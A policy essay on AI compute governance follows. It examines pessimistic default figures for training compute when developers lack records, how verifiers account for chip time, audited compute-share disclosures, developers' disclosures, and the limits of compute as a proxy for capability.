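One rule in the guidelines does resemble a pessimistic default. It applies to a firm that takes another developer's model and trains it further. Such a firm takes on the duties of a provider if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Often it can't know what that was. If it also can't estimate the figure, the guidelines tell it to use the legal threshold instead:

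- If the original is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the trigger is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- If it is any other general-purpose model, the trigger is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A higher estimate of the original model's training compute favors the firm, because it raises the trigger and leaves more room for modification. The cautious assumption is therefore the smallest figure the original could have. A model that belongs to the systemic-risk class because of its compute must have used more than 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 is the lowest value that fits what the firm knows. Assuming a higher value could excuse a firm that should have the duties.

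Suppose a firm uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the firm knows the original figure, its threshold is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and it has no new duties. If it doesn't, it has to use a threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk.

The default can be much stricter than this. A general-purpose model without systemic risk may have used up to 10^25 FLOP. At that limit, the true trigger would be 100 times the substitute, so the substitute could cover a modification that used less than half a per cent of the original compute. The duties are lighter, though, because the firm has to document only its own changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the one-third rule should cover modifiers only in exceptional circumstances.

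The default isn't always the strictest possible value. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally count as general-purpose. In either case, the default of a third of the threshold is higher than a third of the model's actual training compute, so a firm that doesn't know the actual figure gets a more lenient limit.

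The firm also depends on someone else's records, as airlines do for the properties of their fuel. According to the Commission's FAQ, developers must document their computational resources for the authorities. They must also give companies building on their models information on matters such as intended uses, technical requirements and training data, but the FAQ doesn't list compute among these. A modifier can ask the original developer for the compute figure, but the developer may refuse.

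The guidelines contain no such rule for a developer that has lost its own records. If the same logic were applied to the run on 20,000 chips, with the numbers of chips and days known, the strictest assumption would be 100% utilisation, which gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### An illustrative ladder of substitutes

A regulator could rank the substitutes for missing records, as carbon market rules do for lost meter readings, and require the developer to use the best one it can document. Going straight to 100% would ignore evidence that the developer may still have. The ranking below is an illustration that no regulator has adopted. It assumes that the model has 600 billion active parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and actually ran at 35%.

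| Surviving evidence | Figure used | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete utilisation log | 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Log for 60 of the 90 days, with a standard deviation of 2 points | 39% for the missing days | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| No log, but documented parameters and tokens | Model formula plus 7% | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| Only speed tests from before the run, the fastest at 45% | 45% | 6.9 × 10^25 |
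| Only the number of chips and the dates | 100% | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The 7% in the third row is how far the model formula underestimated compute for Llama 3.1. It covers only that source of error, so a regulator might want more than 7%. The fourth row is weaker than it seems because a developer could keep its slow speed tests and lose the fast ones. The tests would be more convincing if the developer had to file them before training began.

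The bottom row is the hardest to set. Using 60%, the top of the typical range, would give 9.2 × 10^25 and avoid assigning an ordinary developer nearly three times its real compute. But a developer that reached 70% would have used 1.08 × 10^26, and it could escape the American thresholds by deleting its log. California's default for unspecified electricity has the same flaw, because it is lower than a coal plant's emissions rate. With a 100% default, no developer could lower its estimate by deleting its log, but no developer achieves 100% in practice. A regulator with good data on the fastest real training runs could choose something in between.

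Other inputs would need their own fallback rules. If the developer can't show which number format it used, the regulator could check the training code. If the code doesn't show it either, the regulator could assume the 8-bit peak speed, which is about twice the 16-bit speed. Together with 100% utilisation, this would bring the estimate in the example to 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

Discarded synthetic data are harder to estimate. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has lost its count of rejected tokens, but a few surviving batches show that it kept between one token in five and one in twenty. The cautious assumption is one in twenty, which would mean it generated 20 trillion tokens to obtain the trillion it used. This raises the estimated total from 1.24 × 10^25 to 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP. If no batch records survive, the only upper limit is the number of tokens the developer's chips could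 have generated in the time available.

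## Chip time that a developer cannot account for

The formulas for a single training run only help if the developer declares the run. To cover undeclared runs, compute accounting starts from the chips. A verifier calculates how much computation a known set of chips could have done and subtracts the uses that the developer has declared and the verifier has checked. The verifier then assesses whether the remainder could contain a training run above the legal threshold.

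*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI development, distinguishes compute accounting from the search for secret data centres. Compute accounting looks for undeclared work in data centres that the verifier already knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the steps a data centre would take. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier confirm the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

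### Fifty thousand chips for 180 days

Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100 chips and the verifier examines a period of 180 days. At peak speed the chips could perform

50,000 × 15,552,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer declares jobs that occupied the chips for 85% of the time, and the verifier confirms them. The other 15% is equivalent to the whole data centre for 27 days, or 7,500 chips for the full period. The largest run that could fit into it is

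remainder = unexplained share × peak capacity × utilisation

This is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, or 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* puts utilisation at 35% to 50% for well-optimised work, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for a competent developer.

| Assumed utilisation | Largest run that fits into the 15% (FLOP) | Unexplained share that could hide 10^25 FLOP | Unexplained share that could hide 10^26 FLOP |
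|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 60% | 6.9 × 10^25 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 40% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.3% | 33% |

Treating the unexplained chip time as training is a conservative default applied to a whole data centre. It assumes that the chips spent all of that time training a single model. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the developer fails the test at any of these speeds. Under the American threshold of 10^26, the developer fails only if the verifier assumes peak speed, which no developer reaches.

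The verifier has to subtract chip time, not FLOP. If the declared jobs ran at 40% utilisation, they performed 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Subtracting that from the peak capacity would leave 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 66% of the total, most of which is the normal gap between peak and actual speed. Subtracting time also has a weakness, because a job that ran far slower than necessary would account for hours that could have gone to other work. The verifier therefore needs to model how fast each declared job should have run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an open research problem.

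Testing each data centre separately can also miss a training run spread over several. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a large model together. If 15% of chip time is unexplained over 180 days, one such group could hide 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is below the EU threshold, but three groups could hide 1.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The unexplained chip time therefore needs to be added up across all the developer's data centres.

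### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Some chips sit idle because data centres keep spares, shut machines down for repair and wait to switch on new racks. If the verifier couldn't confirm that 7% of the chip time in the example was idle, it couldn't rule out 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported computation in that time alone, assuming 40% utilisation. Electricity readings would help, since an idle chip draws much less power than one that is training.

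Other mismatches arise within a declared run. Storing the intermediate results of each token's first pass through the model takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the first pass raises the count in the model formula from six operations per parameter to eight. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a separate problem for compute accounting.

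Suppose a developer uses the model formula to declare a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25.

| | FLOP (× 10^25) |
|---|---|
| Declared, from the model formula | 1.00 |
| After adding operations that the formula leaves out (7%, as for Llama 3.1) | 1.07 |
| After counting the first pass twice | 1.43 |
| Performed by the chips | 1.50 |

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP should take about 7 million chip-hours, but this one takes 10.5 million. A verifier who doesn't know about the recomputation could not account for the extra 3.5 million. A verifier who has read the training code can explain all but 0.07 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5% of the work performed, which could come from steps repeated after crashes or from measurement error.

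A tolerance of 5% on each run would accept this result. A flat tolerance of 50% would also accept it, without anyone having to read the code, but it would give the same allowance to a developer that never recomputes anything. If that developer declared 10^26 FLOP of work, it could hide an undeclared run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP within the tolerance. It is better to correct for recomputation where the code shows it and apply the tolerance only to the remaining discrepancy.

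Even a small percentage allowance can be too generous when it applies to a whole data centre. In the example, 5% of capacity at 40% utilisation is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, the percentage allowed must be smaller for a large data centre than for a small one. Regulators would also have to specify whether repeated operations count towards the threshold, since counting them could raise a run's total from 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

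### Evidence that shrinks the remainder

Four kinds of evidence could turn unexplained chip time into explained time.

| Evidence | What exists in 2026 | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of declared work | Developers can repeat parts of their own runs | Secure data centres where an outsider can do it |
| Cloud usage data | Bills showing chips and hours | Routine use by regulators to check compute |
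| Signed hardware records | Chips that can encrypt data and prove some facts about their configuration | Signed totals of the computation that went into a model |
| Workload logs | Software that records jobs on a cluster | Logs covering a whole company, checked by an outside auditor |

The verifier re-runs declared work by picking segments of a job at random, starting from the developer's saved data and checking whether it gets the same result. It doesn't need many segments, because if 3% of those declared were false, a random sample of 100 would include at least one false segment 95% of the time. This assumes that the verifier can always recognise a false segment. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to pass such checks.

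The segments also reveal the developer's code and data, so Scher and Thiergart require a data centre that all parties trust not to leak them, which they call "a tall order". They were thinking of rival governments. A national regulator could find this easier, since accredited auditors already see confidential records in the carbon market. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in a narrower check that chips only run approved models and train nothing. Lui says that confirming that training stayed below a FLOP limit is arguably harder. The narrower check would still reduce the unaccounted chip time, because it would confirm the time that chips spend serving customers.

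Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because they charge for them. This gives an upper bound on the customer's training compute on those chips. A developer that rented 3,500 H100 chips for 30 days can't have used more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP on them, even at peak speed, so the bill is enough to show that its use of those chips stayed below 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 chips the bound is 2.6 × 10^25, and the developer needs other evidence to show that it stayed below 10^25. The bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering requests, and it leaves out chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere. The EU, California and New York place their reporting duties on the developer rather than the cloud company.

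Signed hardware records would depend less on anyone's honesty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the instructions and data going in and out. The second processor would sign statements about the work with a secret key, which the enclosure would erase if anyone tried to open it. Records from many chips could be combined into one statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure, so a developer worried about trade secrets would have less reason to refuse.

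Chips already have some of the necessary features. "Confidential computing" encrypts the data on a chip and lets the owner prove some things about how the chip is set up. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the versions on AI chips didn't yet support work spread over several chips, which any large training run requires, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version of the sealed design could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reported that verification tools were still not ready to deploy as of 1 December 2026.

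Sensors outside the chip could be an intermediate step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current that a chip draws matches the work its owner declared. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings, compared with the 216 million chip-hours that the data centre in the example would produce. Scher and Thiergart expected power readings to be unreliable against a determined government, but thought they might work if the verifier could briefly see the code and record the power readings of known jobs.

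Workload logs are the most familiar of the four. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) explains that a cluster's configuration doesn't show what is running on it, so engineers need a separate inventory. Companies keep such records for their own purposes and can edit them, so an outsider can rely on them only after comparing them with something the company doesn't control, such as a cloud bill or a power meter.

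### A plan to log all of a company's compute

The most detailed proposal for such logs comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government require AI companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, with auditors checking the shares. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that companies should start by publishing audited figures. The auditors would have to confirm how the compute they can see is allocated and make sure that there is none they can't see, which is the same problem as the remainder.

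A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this could work:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours. The entry also records who ran the job, on which type of chip and when, and which code or model it used.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much time its chips were idle.
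3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it counted as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their example disclosure assigns 64% of compute to capabilities research and development (R&D), 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer work that the company later trains on, 4% to safeguards, 4% to other R&D and 7% to idle chips. These add up to 100%, with no category for unlabeled chip time. The closest thing to a default is the definition of capabilities R&D as "all other R&D compute", meaning any R&D compute that doesn't qualify as having minimal effects on capabilities. An R&D job of unclear purpose therefore counts as capabilities work, which is the conservative choice if the aim is to limit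 such work.

That default doesn't obviously cover hours with no log entry. A company could be tempted to call them idle, the most lenient category. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of its plan using a 15% cap on capabilities work. Suppose a rule set the same cap. A company that reported 12% of its compute as capabilities work and 7% as idle would comply. If it couldn't prove that the chips were idle, and the regulator counted those hours as capabilities work, its share would rise to 19%. Companies would then have a reason to keep power readings, which could help show that chips were idle.

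Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also say explicitly that counting harmless work as capabilities work is much more acceptable than counting capabilities work as harmless. They reject the safest definition, which would include everything an AI company does, partly because it would leave the company no compute for safety research. A default that counts unlabelled jobs as capabilities work would have the same problem, because a safety team with poor records would use up the company's allowance for capabilities work.

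Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but no company has yet tested this. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

If the 6% is a share of all compute, it is probably small enough to show that a company has cut its capabilities work from 64% to 20%, but too large for checking the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the example with 50,000 chips, 6% of capacity is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a run could exceed the threshold and still fit within the error. Even at peak speed, 6% is only 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

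The log would need two changes before a regulator could use it to check individual models. Entries for customer requests name the model, but R&D entries list only the code and datasets, so an auditor would have to work out which jobs belonged to the same model. The log also marks whether an AI model's output feeds into training, and that mark would have to cover the discarded synthetic data that the EU counts.

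## Whether a pessimistic compute figure would change developers' record-keeping

As of December 2026, no law or published proposal seems to assign a deliberately high compute figure to a developer that can't document a training run, for example by treating a lost utilisation log as 100% utilisation. Carbon markets have precedents for this kind of rule.

Some rules and proposals resemble a pessimistic default for missing compute figures. When a firm modifies a model whose training compute is unknown, the European Commission substitutes a low figure, because a high one would favour the firm. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless research as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. They apply this principle to jobs whose size is known, and it doesn't provide an estimate for unrecorded ones.

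The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, is cautious in where it sets the threshold. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. One reason it gives is that algorithms will keep improving before any agreement takes effect. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, is more lenient. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and asks developers to report only the best of several variants of a model in a fixed period, such as six months.

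A low threshold and a high default both bring more training runs under the rules, but only the default gives developers a reason to keep good records. A developer that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation breaks MIRI's limit with or without logs. If the threshold were 10^25 and runs without logs were assumed to have used the hardware at peak speed, the same developer would be below the threshold with logs, but without them its run would be counted as 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed it.

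### A threshold is a single step

A carbon price charges for every tonne, so any operator whose default exceeds its true emissions saves money by measuring. A compute threshold has an effect at only one point. Verifiable records change a developer's duties only if

true compute ≤ threshold < default

and the developer will pay for them only if they cost less than the duties it avoids. At 35% utilisation, a default at peak speed is about 2.9 times the true figure.

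| True compute (FLOP) | Default at peak speed (FLOP) | EU threshold, 10^25 | American threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | Below either way | Below either way |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Records avoid the duties | Below either way |
| 2 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | Above either way | Below either way |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Above either way | Records avoid the duties |
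| 2 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | Above either way | Above either way |

The default therefore matters only for runs between about 3.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in the EU, and between 3.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 in California and New York. If developers paid for each operation, the developer in the bottom row would gain the most from good records, since the default would charge it for 3.7 × 10^26 operations it never performed. Under a threshold rule, its duties would be the same whether or not it kept its logs.

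A forecast gives a rough idea of how many models would fall near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 103 to 306 released models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, with a median of 81. If the roughly 84 models between the two medians were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to 10^26, about 38 would be close enough to 10^26 for the default to matter. The forecast extrapolated trends up to early 2025, and more recent evidence suggests that fewer models have crossed 10^26 than outsiders thought.

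The threshold also reduces what the regulator needs to know. A carbon market has to add up everyone's emissions, but here the regulator only has to sort models into two groups. If every developer below the threshold can easily prove it, the regulator can correctly place those without proof above it, without knowing how far above they are. Any default above the threshold would therefore work. The drawback is that the government learns least about the largest training runs, which it would want to understand before moving the threshold.

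Moving the compute threshold would also change which developers benefit from keeping records. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, a developer that had used 6 × 10^25 would benefit from proving that it was below the new limit, perhaps a year after deleting its logs. A developer that expects such a change has some reason to keep its logs now.

A moving threshold can reverse the effect of a high default. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers thresholds defined relative to the largest training run at the time. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer has lost the utilisation log. A default that assumes peak speed would put that run at 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP and raise the threshold for everyone from 3 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^25. A rival with a documented run of 5 × 10^25 would then escape the duties. To avoid this, the regulator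 would need to use a low figure to set the threshold and a high one to judge the developer that lost the log.

### Limits on shares of compute

A default would matter much more widely if companies faced a cap on the share of compute they spend on improving AI capabilities. The cap in Dean and Larsen's estimate is 15%. This is also a threshold, but companies would choose to work close to it because it restricts the work they most want to do.

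Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours in a reporting period and is allowed to use 15 million of them for capabilities work. If the auditor counts 2 million hours as capabilities work because the company can't show what they were for, its researchers lose 13% of their allowance. Losing the records for 4 million hours would double that, so the loss grows with each missing log entry, just as a company in a carbon market pays for each missing tonne.

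The cap would probably bind at a company like Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Most of the money went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Some of that research concerns safety, and the share of spending may differ from the share of chip-hours, but more than half is still far above 15%.

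Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute shares where misreporting carries penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California requires and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully once a false one carries liability. Liability deters false statements, and a default would also cover hours for which the company has made no statement it can support. Both are useful because, as Lifland argues, a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the restricted work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

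When a cap applies to a share of compute, the conservative way to treat undocumented hours depends on what the company can't prove. Suppose the company has documented 90 million chip-hours, 14 million of them for capabilities work, and says it spent another 10 million serving customers on rented chips. If its claim is accepted, the capabilities share is 14%. If it can't prove that it rented the chips, those hours should stay out of the total, and the share is 15.6%, just over the cap. If it can prove the rental but not the purpose, the hours should count toward both capabilities work and the total, and the share is 24%.

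A rule that limits companies relative to their own past levels creates a larger problem. Suppose it requires a 40% cut from 2026 levels, and a company's 2026 records show 50 million hours of capabilities work, 30 million hours of other work and 20 million unlabelled hours.

| Unlabelled 2026 hours count as | Baseline (million hours) | Later allowance (million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 70 | 42 |
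| Other work | 50 | 30 |

The pessimistic treatment would allow a company with poor records 12 million extra hours of capabilities work in every later period. The regulator should use the low figure for the baseline, as with the Kyoto Protocol's base years, and the high figure afterwards. Announcing this rule in advance would give companies a reason to label their work before any limit exists, because unlabelled hours would shrink their future allowance. The rule wouldn't stop a company from doing extra capabilities work in the baseline year. A flat cap, such as 15%, doesn't need a baseline.

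### What developers have disclosed so far

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. The databases and release reports Costa used had no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private. These 19 include all the sampled closed systems that were released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a figure.

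Costa's selection of systems probably exaggerates this contrast. The audit was meant to link training compute to the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, and Costa chose systems partly for the records this required. Every system in the sample has at least one of the two numbers, and no open-weight system has the task measurement, so an open-weight model without a compute figure may have had no way into the sample. Costa says that the sample isn't a census.

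Open-weight models are also easier to estimate from outside, because one of the inputs to the model formula is public. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group builds its database, says developers often don't report compute in a straightforward way, so its staff have to estimate it. A missing figure can mean that a developer is secretive or that outsiders lack a starting point for an estimate, but it doesn't mean the developer has no records. Costa's conclusion that the gaps are "unlikely to be ignorable" still seems right, since they depend on who built the model and when.

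Anthropic disclosed some information about its models' training on 4 December 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan's article also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind the company's models.

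One such estimate shows how easily this happens. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled having guessed that models in the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The model formula turns these into

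6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic and halved the number of chips. Each change is modest, but together they cut the estimate to a quarter and moved it below the American threshold. A regulator that took its default from outside estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. Willison (2025) reproduces a note from an author whom the company contacted after publication. Anthropic told the author that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Both times, the company spoke up when its true figure was lower than people had assumed, as the disclosure formula predicts.

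But avoiding regulation doesn't seem to have been the main motive in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, says that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. A company trying to escape the rules wouldn't ask for a lower threshold. The disclosure supports Anthropic's case because it suggests that very capable models can fall below the current US threshold. However, it gives only an upper bound on compute for most of the models, without naming them, so an auditor would need the logs for each one.

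Electricity use shows a similar pattern. Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* reports that common benchmarks can overstate by 4 to 20 times the electricity AI models use to answer requests. The benchmarks run a model on isolated hardware, one request at a time, while real services process many requests together. The estimate for a hypothetical company's AI use was 54 tonnes of CO2 equivalent with a benchmark and 3 to 4 tonnes with the most detailed data. Google publishes energy figures per prompt for its Gemini models, and Meta publishes the chip-hours and hardware behind each release of its Llama models. The emissions figures that providers have published were lower than the modelled ones.

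Bistline works for Watershed, which sells emissions software and would benefit from more disclosure, but the technical explanation is convincing. Selection may also widen the gap, because providers with inefficient data centres have less reason to publish.

The compute and electricity cases show that companies dislike being overestimated and that those with good news are more likely to share it. They don't show what a pessimistic default would do, because no company owed anything on the basis of an outsider's estimate. Anthropic, for example, could leave the high estimates of its compute uncorrected indefinitely. A default is also supposed to improve the records themselves, while these cases concern publication, and Anthropic presumably knew its own compute all along.

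Measuring the effect of a default would require comparing the records of developers who faced one with those of similar developers who didn't, using a measure of record quality such as the share of chip-hours with a complete log entry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could eventually help provide that measure. The company has begun publishing how it allocates its compute, and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. If these evaluators recorded how much compute lacked documentation before any rule took effect, researchers could compare that with the amount afterwards.

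### Trade secrets and forged logs

Competitors can see how efficiently a company trains by comparing a model's training compute with its abilities. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a study of how developers could make claims that others can check, expected companies to weigh openness against commercial secrecy and suggested that independent auditors could help.

A threshold would expose little, because a developer only has to prove that its compute stayed below the limit. Anthropic has already voluntarily published a bound of this kind. A cap on compute shares would expose more, since Dean and Larsen want companies to publicly describe a random sample of their projects. Companies could reasonably ask to show those descriptions only to the auditor.

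Developers can also commit to a record before revealing it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer initially give the verifier only hashes of its training transcript. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The developer keeps the transcript, which includes the data, settings and saved versions of the model, until the verifier inspects it. The verifier can then use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered it in the meantime.

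A high default also gives developers more reason to forge logs, as happened with Chinese power companies' coal reports. The best defence is a record that is hard to fabricate afterwards. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a website to which developers stream their training runs. The site verifies each run with little compute and checks hashes of the training data against a central collection of known texts. It also lists unverified runs, so visitors can see which developers' claims they would have to take on trust.

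Petrie and colleagues propose sealed chips, each with a security processor that would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, stating how much computation had gone into it. A verifier could add up the computation by tracing the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started. If the developer left out a stage, the chain of receipts would have a gap, and the regulator could apply a pessimistic figure to that stage alone. However, receipts for a finished model would reveal discarded synthetic data only if the system counted the work behind unused outputs.

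### Small developers

Keeping a verifiable record costs money. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* lists the time lost while training pauses to save the model, the storage for the saved versions, which may take terabytes each, and the compute needed to check them. These costs would probably grow in proportion to the developer's total compute. The paper notes that a cost of 1% of spending on training compute would be far easier to accept than one of 20%.

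A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation takes about 4 million H100 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay $8 million for chip time and between $80,000 and $1.6 million for the records. A start-up that can afford such a run could also afford the lower sum, but it might accept the EU's duties rather than pay the higher one.

Developers well below the threshold wouldn't need these records, since their cloud bills would show that they stayed under it. The burden would fall on the small group of developers whose chips could have exceeded the threshold but didn't. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* opposed a uniform duty to report compute comprehensively, because reporting is costly and the measures of success were unclear. A default is compatible with that view, since it wouldn't burden developers whose hardware was too small to reach the threshold.

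Developers of open-source models could still be unprepared for a pessimistic default. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk should monitor their compute closely, but they are exempt from drawing up the technical documentation in which a compute figure would normally appear. A developer with an open model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore lack the records to show its actual compute, and a pessimistic default could put its figure above 10^25. The Commission could prevent this by asking any developer whose chips could have passed 10^25 FLOP at peak speed to keep a short record of the hardware, dates and token counts.

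### Compute as a measure of capability

Better records of compute are less useful if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training compute reliably produced stronger models. That relationship has since weakened. In its high-effort setting, OpenAI's o1 model answered 77% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which it was probably based on. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

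A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. Most rules would count only the compute used to train the small model. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run.

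Epoch AI nevertheless defends compute, much as Heim and Koessler did, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. That is a good argument for keeping a threshold, but a weaker one for a harsh default. A developer that the default wrongly puts above the line must meet all the duties, while the public benefits less as compute becomes less informative. If the American threshold misses most of the capable models, fixing it is more urgent than adding a harsh default.

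Kaplan would rather track several measures, including a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. One reason is that a company can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no effect on its revenue, because customers don't pay for low loss, but it can't honestly lower a capability score without selling a worse product. Customers don't buy a model for its FLOP count either, so a developer can understate its compute without losing sales. As long as the law relies on compute, it therefore needs records that outsiders can check.

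A pessimistic default could also work for capability tests. A regulator could presume that a model exceeds the capability limit if its developer refuses testing or can't produce the results. Rerunning the test would often settle the question, an option that doesn't exist when a training log has been deleted.

### Fairness and the EU's powers

A pessimistic default could treat a developer that lost its logs in a fire as having crossed the threshold, even if it never came near it. That reverses the usual rule that the accuser proves the case. The AI Act already does something similar for models above 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that they have high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission says that a provider that disputes this must produce the evidence. But that presumption starts from an established amount of compute, whereas a default would presume the compute as well because the records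 are missing.

Using a pessimistic compute figure is easier to defend if it leads to duties rather than punishment. A developer wrongly classed as having a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it and report incidents, which is expensive but does no lasting harm to its reputation. Fining the same developer for failing to notify the Commission of a crossing that may never have happened would be much harsher. A fine for not keeping the required documents avoids this problem because the authority can prove that they are missing.

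The AI Act gives the Commission powers of each kind:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Could it support a default? |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance | It can bring out surviving evidence but doesn't produce a figure |
| Designate a model as having systemic risk (Article 52(4)) | When capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models | Partly, because estimates of compute are among the criteria |
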